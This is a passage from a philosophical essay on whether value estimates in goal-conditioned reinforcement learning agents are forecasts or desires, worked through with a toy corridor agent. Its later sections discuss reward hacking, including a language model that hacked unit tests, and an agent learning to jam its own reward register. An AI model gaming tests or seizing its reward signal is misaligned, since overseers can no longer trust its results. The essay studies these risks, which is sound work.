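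This experiment had no planner for comparison, because Carvalho and colleagues knew of none that could find new objects from such a limited view without being told how the environment was structured. Their simulations of preplay used a perfect model of the game. People would have to learn a model first, and any mistake in it, such as remembering a gap where there is a wall, would carry over into the values they stored.

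## Does the case separate prediction from motivation?

A network can give a good estimate for a goal that its agent is not pursuing. We can use this to argue that estimating a return is different from wanting it. Suppose an operator commands goal A in the corridor, so that the agent walks toward cell 1, while goal B remains cell 5. The argument has three premises:

1. For goal B, the network's output is an estimate of return, which can be right or wrong.
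2. That output does not steer the agent toward B.
3. The output for goal A comes from the same weights and the same kind of training. It differs only in the goal the network receives as input.

If these claims are true, estimating a goal's return is not enough for motivation. The estimate for A also affects the agent's actions, because the operator has selected A and the action rule uses the values for A.

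The corridor network estimates what its own agent could collect, and it learned to do so by reinforcement learning. This makes it a stronger test than a program that forecasts a stranger's lottery winnings, which would also estimate a return without wanting it. Anyone who thinks that such training gives a network a desire for reward has to explain why the estimate for B is not a desire too.

### Is the estimate for B a prediction?

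The value of 0.9 for B is the return the agent would collect if it pursued B. A critic could object that this is not a plain forecast, because "pursuing B" already describes the agent as motivated.

But a person can correctly believe that robbing a shop would bring in £500 without wanting to rob it. We can also describe the estimate without the word "pursue". In the corridor, pursuing B means moving right in every cell, so the estimate is right if an agent that keeps moving right from cell 3 enters cell 5 on its second move. The policy is a condition in the estimate, like "if it stays dry" in a forecast about a cricket match.

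A harder version of this objection is that a UVFA's learning target uses the best next action according to its own estimates, so the estimates help define the policy they are about. Suppose an error in training raises Q(3, left, B) to 0.95 and leaves every other value correct. V(3, B) is then 0.95, only slightly above the best possible return of 0.9. But an agent that used these values to pursue B would step left from cell 3, step right from cell 2, and repeat this forever, so its return would be 0. The estimate is therefore too high by 0.05 as a prediction of the best possible return and by 0.95 as a prediction of this agent's return. It is a prediction either way, but we have to specify which return we mean.

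A UVFA also produces no number for B while it runs with A as its input. It can make a prediction about B, but it may seem not to have made one. People hold most of their beliefs in the same way, since someone who is not thinking about Paris still believes that it is in France. The all-goals network LEO avoids this problem because each pass produces values for all 512 of its goals.

The estimate might still not be a belief. Kearney and Pilarski examine only truth and justification, though they note that theories of knowledge usually require belief too. They mention people with blindsight, who do better than chance on some visual tasks without believing that their answers are accurate. On many accounts, a belief is a state ready to guide action. The estimate for B meets that condition, because it would guide the agent as soon as the operator commanded B. But someone could argue from the same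 readiness that the agent is already motivated to reach B.

### Does the estimate leave the agent unmoved?

Values for unpursued goals affect behaviour through shared features, planning, the choice of what to practise and penalties on side effects. Most of these effects are compatible with the argument, because its premise is only that the estimate for B does not steer the agent toward B. For example, a penalty on changes to B's value discourages the agent from moving toward B as well as away from it.

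The premise fails for an agent that sets its own goals and always chooses the one with the highest value from its current position. Suppose its estimates are 0.9 for B and 0.6 for another goal, C, so it chooses B. If we raised the estimate for C to 0.95 before it chose, it would choose C instead. The test for a motivation was to change a state and see whether behaviour shifts toward a different outcome, and the estimate for C passes that test before C is the commanded goal. The premise therefore holds only when the goal comes from outside the agent, or from a rule that does not favour high values.

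Even with an operator in charge, the agent may want B all along, on the condition that someone commands it. While walking to cell 1, it would turn round if the operator commanded B. *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing* (2024) defends the view that to desire something is to be disposed to act and react in a characteristic pattern. People keep their desires while they are busy with something else, and a sleeping novelist may still want to finish her book.

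One reply is that a disposition to acquire a desire differs from a desire that is temporarily idle. Water at room temperature is disposed to freeze when it gets cold enough, but it is not solid. A taxi driver will go to any address in the city if a passenger asks, but it would be odd to say she wants to go to all of them.

Idle desires also tend to show in small choices. Someone who misses a friend may take the route to work that passes the friend's house, if it adds no distance. The corridor agent shows no such tendency. Suppose cell 3 had a switch that changed the command from A to B. The agent's values for A are calculated as if it will keep pursuing A whatever happens, so pressing the switch counts as a wasted move. Pressing it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, compared with 0.9 for walking left, so the agent never does it.

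I think these signs suggest that the agent does not want B now but would want it if commanded. A dispositionalist could answer that the agent already wants B in a thin sense, because it has part of the usual pattern of dispositions. The dispute is then about how much of that pattern a desire requires, which we can't settle by examining the network.

The taxi driver example suggests another possibility, that the agent has a single standing motivation to reach whatever is commanded. We can describe the network this way by treating the command as part of the state. "Cell 3 with A commanded" and "cell 3 with B commanded" are then two states, and one reward function covers both by giving a reward of 1 for reaching the commanded cell. Under this description, the network is an ordinary value function. Its estimate for B is the value of a state the agent is not in, and every ordinary value function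 contains such estimates.

This weakens the argument, because unpursued goals now look like unvisited states. The remaining difference is that an ordinary agent will move toward an unvisited state if the state has a high value and some action leads there. In the corridor without the switch, no action leads from a state with A commanded to one with B commanded, so the estimate for B cannot attract the agent, however high it is.

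The objection still holds as a point about what the agent wants, which could be one general thing or a different thing under each command. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* argues that an agent's values can lie partly in how it divides the possible states, as well as in its estimates of reward and expected return. Here, both ways of dividing the states fit the same weights, so examining the weights would not tell us which is correct.

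### Does its role make an estimate a desire?

The outputs for A and B have similar origins, but the agent acts on only the output for A. Many philosophers think a state's role makes it a desire. If they are right, the output for A might be a desire because it guides the agent's actions, whatever it has in common with the output for B.

We can isolate the role of the output by keeping the input the same. Suppose an engineer gives two copies of the network cell 3 and goal A, then connects one copy to the agent's motors and the other to a screen. Both produce 0.9 for moving left, but only the first affects where the agent goes. If the first output is a desire and the second is not, the difference must come from how the outputs are used.

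A defender of the argument can accept this, since the conclusion was that motivation requires an agent to use an estimate as well as have one. But the objection does block the stronger conclusion that the estimate for A is only a prediction, or that one part of the agent predicts while another part wants, because the same estimate may both predict the return and motivate the agent.

Philosophers have long disputed whether a single state can both predict and motivate. Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the shopping does not match the list, the man has made a mistake, but if the detective's record does not match the shopping, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers call this a difference in "direction of fit". Beliefs, like the record, are supposed to match the world, while desires, like the list, are satisfied when the world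 matches them.

The philosopher Michael Smith made this more precise in a passage that Sobel and Copp (2001) quote and criticise in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. He says, roughly, that a belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that it is false, while a desire tends to last when it is unmet and disposes the person to satisfy it.

Suppose the operator commands B and someone builds a wall in front of cell 5. While learning continues, each failed attempt lowers the estimate for moving right, as it should lower a belief. The goal input stays at B and the agent keeps trying, as it would with a desire. By Smith's test, then, even the estimate for the commanded goal is more like a belief than a desire.

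The test is unreliable, though. Sobel and Copp describe Fred, who believes that it will not rain although he admits that the black clouds make it look likely, and Sue, whose desire to support a football team lasts only until it starts losing. Goal-conditioned agents can behave like either of them. If engineers freeze the weights after training, the estimate for moving right stays at 0.9 however often the agent hits the wall. The test would count that estimate as a desire, but it would be strange if freezing the weights had turned a forecast into a desire. If a scheduler drops goals that the agent fails to reach, the goal input disappears, as Sue's desire does.

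Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, argued that no state could have both directions of fit, because such a state would be incoherent. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare respond that the two directions can apply to different contents. Believing that racism is wrong might come with a desire for less racism, which is not a desire to make the belief true or false. Similarly, the estimate for A is a forecast that moving left will bring a return of 0.9, and it steers the agent toward cell 1. The forecast can be accurate while the agent is still outside cell 1 and its aim is unmet.

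Simple feedback loops may work in the same way. *Valent Representation* describes a node that becomes more active as food runs low and so triggers feeding. The node both registers the shortage and directs the response, and neither job needs a separate representation.

Steering may still seem too little to count as wanting, since a thermostat steers the temperature of a room. The estimate for B doesn't steer at all, so this objection gives us no reason to count it as wanting. The objection does weaken what we can say about A, because selection and use give its estimate only a minimal kind of motivation. If wanting requires more than steering, something else would have to supply the rest.

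### Belief in the weights and desire in the input

The Humean theory of motivation separates belief from desire most sharply. Sinhababu defends a version in which action requires only a desire and a belief about means. Smith argues that a motivating reason involves a desire because it involves having a goal, and having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, which is what a desire is.

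The corridor agent seems to fit this theory well. Its goal input is the desire to be in cell 5, and its values are beliefs about how to get there. When the operator switches the goal, the input changes but the weights stay the same, much as a person can come to want something else without changing their beliefs about the world. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) presents a computational model in which the currently active goal likewise selects actions that are likely to achieve it.

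But the goal input does not motivate the agent on its own either. Suppose a programmer changes the action rule so that the agent takes the action with the lowest value. With B as the input, the agent in cell 3 now moves left, away from cell 5, because 0.729 is lower than 0.9. The input and the estimates have not changed. A Humean could locate the desire in the input and the action rule together. That seems reasonable to me, but it makes the desire less like a separate item that an operator can swap.

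The estimates also contain more than beliefs about means. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent is indifferent between certain arrival in three moves and a 90% chance of arrival in two. At 0.99, these options are worth about 0.98 and 0.89, so the agent takes the certain route. The designer's choice of discount factor sets how much delay matters, which looks like a preference, and it affects every value the network learns. A Humean can treat the discount as a belief about the chance of being interrupted, but only if such a chance exists. Kaelbling's table comes closer to pure beliefs about means, at least when moves are deterministic, because it records only step counts.

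### Desire as treating something as a reward

Timothy Schroeder, and later Schroeder with Nomy Arpaly, argued that to desire something is to represent it as a reward, meaning that representing it helps produce the kind of signal that drives reward-based learning. They see acting to get the thing and being pleased to have it as typical effects of the desire, not the desire itself.

All-goals updates create a problem for this theory. When an agent pursuing A steps into cell 4, the training program generates a reward of 1 for the goal of reaching cell 4. If any such signal is enough for desire, the agent desires every cell it has a goal for, including cells it has never sought. The signals for cell 4 and for the commanded goal both work by correcting an estimate, and the difference is again that the agent acts only on the estimate for the commanded goal. A defender could say that a genuine reward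 signal has to strengthen a tendency to act, but that reply relies on the same difference.

An agent that has finished learning is also a difficult case. The physical robot arm ran without a critic or a reward signal, and it still moved boxes to their targets. On Schroeder's theory, it either acted without a desire or kept one because of how it had learned. Schroeder could accept that, since he does not define desire by motivation, but then his theory does not really explain what steers the arm.

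The case's distinction between treating something as a reward and expecting it to lead to one is still important. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows what can happen when a designer confuses the two. In its example, a common state has a reward of 0, a middle state has a reward of −1, and a goal state has a large reward. The agent can get stuck in the common state for a long time. From the middle state it can stay there or move on to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the common state.

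Suppose the goal is worth 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds one time in 100. A full circuit takes 102 steps on average and earns a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. The middle state has a high value because it leads to the goal. If a designer mistakes a little of that value for reward and gives the middle state a reward of 1, the agent can earn 1 per step by staying there, compared with about 0.21 by completing circuits. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

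Marklund and colleagues also prove that a common way of learning rewards from human choices can produce this confusion, because people choose partly by what they expect to happen later. In the corridor, Q(s, a, g) is a value even when g is the commanded goal. On the reward-based theory, the estimate for A is therefore also a forecast of how far the agent will satisfy a desire, rather than a desire itself.

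### Value estimates as what moves an agent

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, rejects the division into beliefs and desires. In the abstract of his University of Oslo talk *Human Agent Architecture Has a Valuationist Structure*, he claims that agents always act on representations of value, which are simple estimates of how good or bad each option is. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) defines value by its effect on decisions and sets aside its links with pleasure.

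De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, also holds that value representations indicate expected value and steer behaviour. He gives the example of wanting a doughnut, reading that it has 600 calories, and wanting it less. New information changes the estimate, and the motivation changes with it. His dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, compares estimating an option's value to estimating its weight, since both depend on evidence, but adds that only estimates of value govern what a person does.

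On this view, called valuationism, the estimate for A is both a forecast and a motive. The estimate for B is not a counterexample, because the agent does not use it to choose what to do. A valuationist can therefore accept every premise of the argument, and would disagree with the Humean only about whether the agent also needs a separate desire.

The estimates can't explain the choice between goals. From cell 3, the best moves toward A and B have the same value, 0.9, and the agent goes left only because of the command. De Font-Reaulx describes a mind that tracks one quantity, basic value, which regulates motivation in proportion to its size, but the corridor network estimates a separate return for every goal. A valuationist could say that the one quantity is the return on the commanded goal, which treats the command as part of the state. On that view, the command is more like information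 about where value lies than like a desire.

The size of the estimates is a further difficulty. Sripada requires a common currency of value to carry magnitudes and not just a ranking, but the greedy rule uses only the ranking. With A commanded, raising the value of moving right from 0.729 to 0.85 changes nothing for a greedy agent, but it would affect one that chooses each action with a probability that depends on its value:

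P(a) ∝ exp( Q(s, a, g) / τ )

τ sets how random the choices are. At τ = 0.1, the change would lower the chance of moving left from 85% to 62%. The same network's estimates therefore fit Sripada's description better under some action rules than others.

Some agents do not consult values when they act. Sripada discusses an objection from Hayden and Niv about learning methods that store a probability for each action but not its value. In rock, paper, scissors, such a method might learn to play each option a third of the time. Sripada replies that these methods use accumulated reward to decide how far to adjust each probability. The agent therefore uses value to learn, even if it does not consult value when it acts.

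That reply explains how the robot arm came to move boxes, but no critic was estimating values while the arm moved. Either the actor's weights count as value representations, which stretches the term, or the arm acted without any. Sripada treats his view as an empirical claim about people that could turn out to be false in some areas, so an exception in a machine would not refute it. The arm does show that a system can act without using an estimate of return.

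In a related dispute about pleasure and displeasure, Carruthers (2023) compares evaluativism, the view that these states represent how good or bad something is, with imperativism, the view that they work more like commands. The corridor agent has a part of each kind, since its estimates are evaluations and its goal input is an instruction.

### Many predictors, one of which steers

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, has proposed that it contains many learned predictors working side by side. One might predict whether a person is about to eat, another whether they will release the stress hormone cortisol, and another whether they will get goosebumps. The predictors all learn in much the same way. Innate circuits occasionally supply the true signal, and in between, each predictor adjusts its current prediction toward its next one, as in temporal-difference learning.

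One of these predictors forecasts valence, a general signal of how good or bad things are, and serves as the brain's value function. Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold and going upstairs for a sweater. The warmth comes only at the end, and predicting it keeps the person climbing.

In this account, the valence predictor motivates because innate circuits use its output to decide whether to continue with a plan. They use other predictions to prepare the body, for example by making digestive enzymes before a meal. Engineers make similar choices by hand. Kearney and Pilarski mention systems for bionic limbs and laser welding that learn predictions from experience, while their designers specify how those predictions affect control.

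Byrnes's account therefore supports the idea that the same kind of learning can produce both motivating and non-motivating estimates. But a cortisol predictor estimates what is going to happen, as Horde's prediction demons did, whereas the corridor agent's estimate for B is about what would happen if it pursued B. The other predictors in Byrnes's account may also influence what a person does through the innate circuits, since a prediction of food can count for more when the person is hungry. And because the wiring is innate, no command can make the goosebumps predictor take over the valence predictor's role.

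### Wiring the goal in place

Suppose an engineer permanently sets the corridor agent's goal input to A while A is the commanded goal. The weights don't change, and the agent walks to cell 1 exactly as before, but it can no longer receive any other command.

The engineer can then remove the goal input. Each unit in the network's first layer adds up its weighted inputs and a constant. If a unit computes 0.2s + 0.5g + 0.1 and g is always 1, the result is always 0.2s + 0.6, so she can delete g and change the constant to 0.6. Doing this for every unit leaves an ordinary value function, Q(s, a), with no trace of having accepted other goals. In LEO, she would keep one row of the output and delete the other 511.

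The estimate for moving left from cell 3 is still 0.9 and still correct, so if it was a forecast before the change, it is a forecast now. It also steers the agent exactly as it did before. The estimate for B therefore does not show that the fixed agent's value function only predicts, nor does the fact that the estimate for moving left now always steers the agent show that it has stopped being a prediction.

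The Humean reading becomes harder to apply. When the goal was an input, a Humean could identify the desire with that input. Now the constant 0.6 combines the unit's old constant with the effect of the goal, so the engineer has no separate part to switch. A Humean can still say that the agent wants to be in cell 1, since it behaves as it did when cell 1 was the goal input. But this defines the desire by what the whole system does, and the division between weights and input was specific to the earlier design.

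Valuationism handles the change more easily, because the same numbers guide the same actions throughout. On Byrnes's account, the engineer has given one estimate the kind of fixed connection to action that the valence predictor has. On the reward-based theory, the verdict depends on later training. If training continues with rewards for A alone, no signal would sustain any desires for other cells that an all-goals update had given the agent.

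The agent no longer has a conditional motivation toward B, since no command would now send it there. An experimenter also can no longer tell whether the agent wants cell 1 or wants whatever the operator commands. Before the change, the experimenter could have commanded B and watched which way the agent went.

She could still alter the estimates directly. If she raised the estimated value of moving right in cell 3 to 1, the agent would go right, and we could describe it as acting on a false forecast or as having acquired a new desire. She could also still get an estimate that doesn't guide any action by connecting a copy of the network to a screen, but she would have to build that copy herself, because the agent no longer contains estimates for goals it is not pursuing.

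## What follows for agents with one fixed goal

Many trained agents have a single reward function and no goal input. We can read such an agent's value function, V(s), as V(s, g) with the goal g fixed. The corridor agent can estimate the return on B without seeking B, but this does not by itself show that an ordinary agent merely predicts its reward.

That conclusion is partly right. V(s) learns by the same rule as V(s, g) and has to meet the same standard of accuracy, so if the estimate for B is a prediction, so is V(s).

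In the corridor example, an operator can control whether the agent uses its estimate for B by changing the command. An agent with one fixed goal has no command to change, and its estimates may guide every action it takes. An estimate can exist without guiding action, but we can't infer from this whether V(s) guides a particular agent. To find out, we have to look at how that agent uses V(s), and common designs differ a good deal.

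### Agents that act on their values

A value-based agent chooses each action by comparing Q(s, a) across its available actions. If the corridor agent's fixed goal is A (cell 1), it walks left from cell 3 because the value of moving left is 0.9 and the value of moving right is 0.729.

Even when an agent has one fixed goal, its values can be wrong as forecasts and still lead it to the same actions. In cell 4, the values for this agent are 0.81 for moving left and 0.656 for moving right. If a programmer adds 1 to both, they become badly wrong as forecasts, since no policy can earn more than 1 in total. But the agent still goes left from cell 4, because the gap between the two values has not changed.

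The separation lasts only while the weights are frozen. If learning continues, the next move from cell 3 to cell 4 has a target of 0.9 × 1.81, or about 1.63. Once the estimate for moving right from cell 3 has risen past 0.9, the agent goes right. The inflated values in cell 4 did not change what the agent did there, but they now lead it to move from cell 3 into cell 4. When an agent keeps learning from its own values, it is hard to treat any part of them as a pure forecast.

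### Critics that training leaves behind

The physical robot arm, by contrast, ran without its critic. Language models trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor–critic method, also need a critic only during training. The language model is the actor, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to its answer. The critic estimates the reward that the finished answer will get.

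Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, give the critic information that the actor never sees, such as the reference answer to a maths problem. Suppose the correct answer is 42 and the actor makes a mistake that will lead it to 24. A good critic's estimate should fall at the mistake. This estimate cannot be the actor's own expectation of reward, because the actor has no access to the reference answer.

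The critic can still affect the actor through training. PPO scores each action by its advantage over the return the critic predicted. A setting called λ controls how much that score depends on the critic's estimates for later states (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026, *To Critic Or Not To Critic*). At λ = 1, the score uses the actual reward, and the critic supplies only the prediction subtracted from it.

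Suppose the actor gives answers X and Y equally often, and X earns 1 while Y earns 0. A critic that predicts 0.5 gives X an advantage of 0.5 and Y an advantage of −0.5. A critic that wrongly predicts 0.9 gives them 0.1 and −0.9. The gap is 1 either way, so on average training pushes the actor toward X equally strongly, though the second critic's error makes the updates noisier. At a lower λ, an error can also change the average direction of the updates, because the critic's estimate replaces part of the outcome.

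At λ = 1, a critic may forecast reward accurately throughout training without its estimates ever favouring one answer over another. Such a critic is about as pure a predictor as an actor–critic system can contain. We can infer little about the actor from this, however, because the rewards shaped the actor directly and may have led it to seek them.

The actor and critic are not always separate. *SAPO* (2026) represents the policy, the state value and the action value in a single model. An engineer could ignore the value outputs after training, but the weights that produced them would remain, and the policy would still use some of those weights to choose actions.

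### Training without a critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no learned critic at all. For each task, the training program samples several attempts and gives attempt i the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Every token in an attempt shares that attempt's advantage, including any wrong turns on the way to a right answer. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is 0.

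The mean of 0.25 estimates the return on this task. But the program gets it by counting after the attempts are over, and the language model never receives it.

GRPO became popular with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as "rapidly becoming the standard" for training agents, and *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, uses it for the baselines released with the models. According to Wei and colleagues, the open-source community has largely abandoned critics since DeepSeek-R1, although interest in them has recently revived.

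*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) is part of that revival. Its method makes one attempt per task and uses a critic to judge it, which avoids waiting for the slowest attempt in a group. The method scored about four percentage points higher than an improved version of GRPO on four sets of maths problems, and it was used in training GLM-5.2, a large open model. In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally led when each update used few attempts, while GRPO often caught up or overtook it with larger batches. We therefore can't assume either way whether a language model in 2026 was trained with a critic.

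A model trained without a critic may still contain information about its return. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the signal passed backwards through the network to adjust its weights approximates the slope of the value function. This slope describes how the expected return would change if the state changed slightly. The paper's exact result replaces the choice of discrete tokens with continuous quantities, and the match for real language models is approximate. Even if the match is close, the signal exists only during the backward pass, so the model doesn't compute it while writing an answer.

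*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) is more relevant because it trains a value estimator on the language model's internal states. The method samples two answers to each prompt and uses the internal states from one to predict the reward for the other. This can only help if those states carry information about reward, such as how hard the problem is. But an estimator can extract information that the model never uses. To test for motivation, a researcher would have to alter that information inside the model and see whether its answers shifted toward a different outcome.

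Whether models like these have a value function is a separate question from whether they seek reward. GRPO, like the evolutionary methods described earlier, could produce a model that seeks reward but has no value function.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

Alex Turner, who also worked on attainable utility preservation, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents generally do not pursue reward itself. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. An example would be a person who would rather have the brain's reward signal for eating pizza than the pizza.

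Turner imagines someone training a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, which are mostly about rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because reward has never strengthened a tendency to seek it. A robot that cares about rubbish even has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it might change what the robot cares about.

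Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If an agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. I think this answers the objection that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward must produce agents that seek reward. But it also means that selection alone doesn't favour seeking the things that accompany reward over seeking reward itself.

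Turner also considers the proofs that some algorithms find the policy with the highest return. If a very rewarding drug were available on the other side of the world, such an algorithm would pass the drug's value back, state by state, until the agent set off to get it. But the proofs assume that the agent has tried everything or has a complete model of the world, and neither is true of real agents. In 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without modeling what actions lead to.

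Critics reply that this leaves out some of the most important algorithms. AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, looks ahead through possible moves and uses a network trained on wins and losses to evaluate the positions it reaches. The further it searches, the more its choices depend on actual wins and losses instead of the network's estimates, and it will sacrifice pieces if this makes winning more likely. Turner accepts that a system optimises reward if it mostly searches for it directly, but denies that AlphaZero does this, because so much of its skill lies in the learned evaluations.

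The critics also argue that a policy-gradient method can produce a reward-seeker. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward of 1, and which lever does so changes from time to time. A network with no memory learns to pull whichever lever gave the reward in training, and keeps pulling it after the reward moves to the other lever. A network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to switch levers after a few unrewarded pulls, and it still switches once its weights are frozen. If an experimenter fed it false readings showing that the left lever had stopped giving rewards, it would move to the right one. Reward readings clearly steer this network, even though a method that Turner's essay covers could have trained it.

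Rewards give a lever-pulling agent information that guides its choices, but it is harder to say whether the agent wants reward. To apply Turner's definition, we would have to offer it a choice between reward and completing its task, but its whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward. AlphaZero raises the same difficulty, because it is rewarded for winning and a normal game never separates reward from winning.

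Reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted, has made the dispute more pressing. In a review posted under Turner's essay, Olli Järviniemi agrees that it is not true by definition that agents seek reward, but he thinks various forms of reward-seeking are very likely. He cites the real example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model that hacked the unit tests meant to check its code.

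Turner has since argued that the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. A model may find an unintended solution, such as writing the expected test outputs into its program, or it may try to raise the reward number for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function. Most observed cases are unintended solutions. That is a fair reason to think they don't refute the essay, but they don't confirm it either. Passing the tests earned the reward in training, so a model with the goal of passing tests and a model with the goal of getting reward would both have written in the expected outputs.

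Turner has also withdrawn his 2022 argument that reward-seeking was unlikely partly because an agent early in training would not yet be thinking about reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have a tendency to seek it, which reinforcement learning could strengthen.

### Adding maximum reward to the goal set

The corridor agent shows that an agent with a goal-conditioned value function can estimate the return on an outcome without seeking it. A trained agent may therefore contain an accurate estimate of its future reward without wanting that reward. The example does not show that any given agent fails to seek reward, so it does not directly support Turner's prediction about how trained agents turn out.

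A harder test makes the reward signal one of the goals. Suppose the corridor has a register that displays the reward for the commanded goal at each step, and a button in cell 5 that jams the register at 1, its maximum. We add a goal M, which is to jam the register. From cell 3, this takes two moves and a press, so V(3, M) = 0.9² = 0.81.

The network can learn this value while the agent pursues other goals. The button jams the register whichever goal the operator has commanded, so if the agent presses it by accident, an all-goals update can count the press as a success for M. The agent then has a correct estimate, 0.81, of what it would gain by seizing its own reward signal, but it still walks left when commanded to reach cell 1.

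If M were worded as "the register reads 1", the command would affect which events count as success. Under command A, the register displays the reward for A, so reaching cell 1 would also achieve M. From cell 3, an agent seeking a high reading would walk left, as would an agent pursuing cell 1, because cell 1 is two moves away and the button takes three actions. From cell 4, the agent pursuing cell 1 would still go left, but the one pursuing the reading would go right, because the button takes one move and a press, for a value of 0.9, while cell 1 is three moves away, for a value of 0.81.

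An operator could command the agent to jam the register, and the agent could then use its existing estimates for M to reach the button with no further training. An agent that always chose the goal with the highest estimated value would pursue M from cell 4 even without a command, because M is worth 0.9 there and A is worth 0.81.

The agent could also learn to seek the button while its command is still A. This can happen if the training program reads the reward for A from the register instead of calculating it from the agent's position. If the agent presses the button while exploring under command A, the register holds 1 on every step from then on, and the program records each 1 as reward for A. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted rewards add up to 10. From cell 3, going to the button is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, while walking to cell 1 is worth 0.9. Once the agent has learned these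 values for A, it goes to the button.

That change does not depend on the estimate for M. It would happen even if an engineer deleted M from the goal set, because the training program has changed what the values for A predict. They now accurately predict what the register will display, but are poor predictions of reaching cell 1. Sutton and Barto's rule that an agent must not be able to change its reward at will is meant to exclude this situation.

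An agent with one fixed goal has no M to command or choose, but it can still learn to seek the button through its ordinary reward. A value-based agent must press the button at least once to learn this, unless its network happens to generalise a high value to pressing it. With GRPO, the agent must press the button in one of the sampled attempts, and that attempt must score above the group's mean. Both cases fit Turner's advice to keep the button away from an agent early in training.

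A planner with a good model of the corridor might not need any such experience. If it scores each plan by the register reading it predicts, it can work out that pressing the button gives the best score and go there on its first day. Another planner may make the same forecasts, including the jammed register, and still walk to cell 1 because it scores plans by the agent's predicted position.

### Goals that arrive in a prompt

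A language-model agent can receive a different goal in every prompt with no change to its weights, so in this respect it is more like the corridor network than an agent with one fixed goal. Hindsight relabelling can also be applied to language-model agents. *AgentHER* (2026) uses one language model to write a new user request that a failed attempt would have fully satisfied, and a second to check that the attempt supports every claim in the request. This checker replaces the simple program that identified which cell an agent had reached.

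V(s, g) usually has no counterpart. A model trained with GRPO has no output that gives its expected return on the prompted goal, let alone on another goal. *RELACE* (2026) comes close to the experiment of switching the goal input. After an attempt ends, it adds the observed outcome to the prompt as the target and measures the probability that the frozen model assigns to the same action under the old and new prompts. Suppose the probability of opening a drawer rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the prompt names the spoon that the agent eventually found there. This shows that the prompt influences the action, but it does not give an estimate of return, because the model may readily open drawers for goals at which it usually fails.

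Researchers can add the missing estimates from outside. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025), in *Planning without Search*, train a small goal-conditioned value function, Q(s, thought, g), to advise a language model that they do not retrain. A thought is a strategy the model is considering, and g is a possible future:

1. An ordinary language-model agent produces recordings of a task, such as persuading someone to donate to a charity.
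2. A language model summarises the situations in the recordings and converts the summaries and thoughts into lists of numbers.
3. The small network learns how likely each thought is to lead to various later situations.
4. During a new conversation, the agent proposes a thought and considers some good and bad futures. The network estimates how likely each one is.
5. The agent revises its thought in light of these estimates.

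In the paper's illustration, the agent considers stressing the charity's credibility. A single network estimates a 40% chance that the listener feels reassured and a 30% chance that the listener finds the agent too vague to trust. Both estimates influence what the agent says next, but the first counts in favour of the strategy and the second against it. The language model makes that distinction from the task in its prompt, as the network has no input or output that marks a future as good or bad.

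The agent predicts distrust without pursuing it as a goal, and uses the estimate to avoid it. The mismatched estimates discussed earlier matter here because the agent needs the chance of distrust if it continues to seek a donation. The learning method that Hong and colleagues adapted can give extra weight to the outcomes that are best for the goal it is scoring. The more it does so, the closer the estimate comes to the chance of distrust if the agent were trying to cause it, which exaggerates the risk. They also draw training goals from later in the same recording, as hindsight relabelling does, so the estimates may be too high when chance affects how a listener responds.

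*Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) uses a language model as a critic that outputs text instead of a number. The critic learns to predict a summary of what will follow an action, using a form of temporal-difference learning, and then writes a critique of the action that refers to those futures. The summary resembles successor features because it describes what will happen before the critic evaluates it.

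The analogy between a prompt and a commanded goal is weakest for goals that lie in the model's weights. A prompt mixes the goal with instructions, background and the history of the task, and training may also have given the model aims that persist whatever the prompt contains. Suppose one model tries to do what each prompt asks, and another tries to produce whatever will score well with the grader used in training. If the grader has always rewarded doing what the prompt asked, both models will switch tasks when the user changes the request. Changing the prompt would show that both models respond to it, just as changing the goal input can show whether an agent is ignoring it, but it would not show which model has which goal.

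An experimenter would need a request on which the two aims conflict, such as asking for working code when the model can see that the grader checks only for a particular printed line. A model that aims to fulfill the request would write working code even if the code didn't print the line, and one that aims to satisfy the grader would print the line even if the code failed. If a model did both, the test would not show which aim it had.
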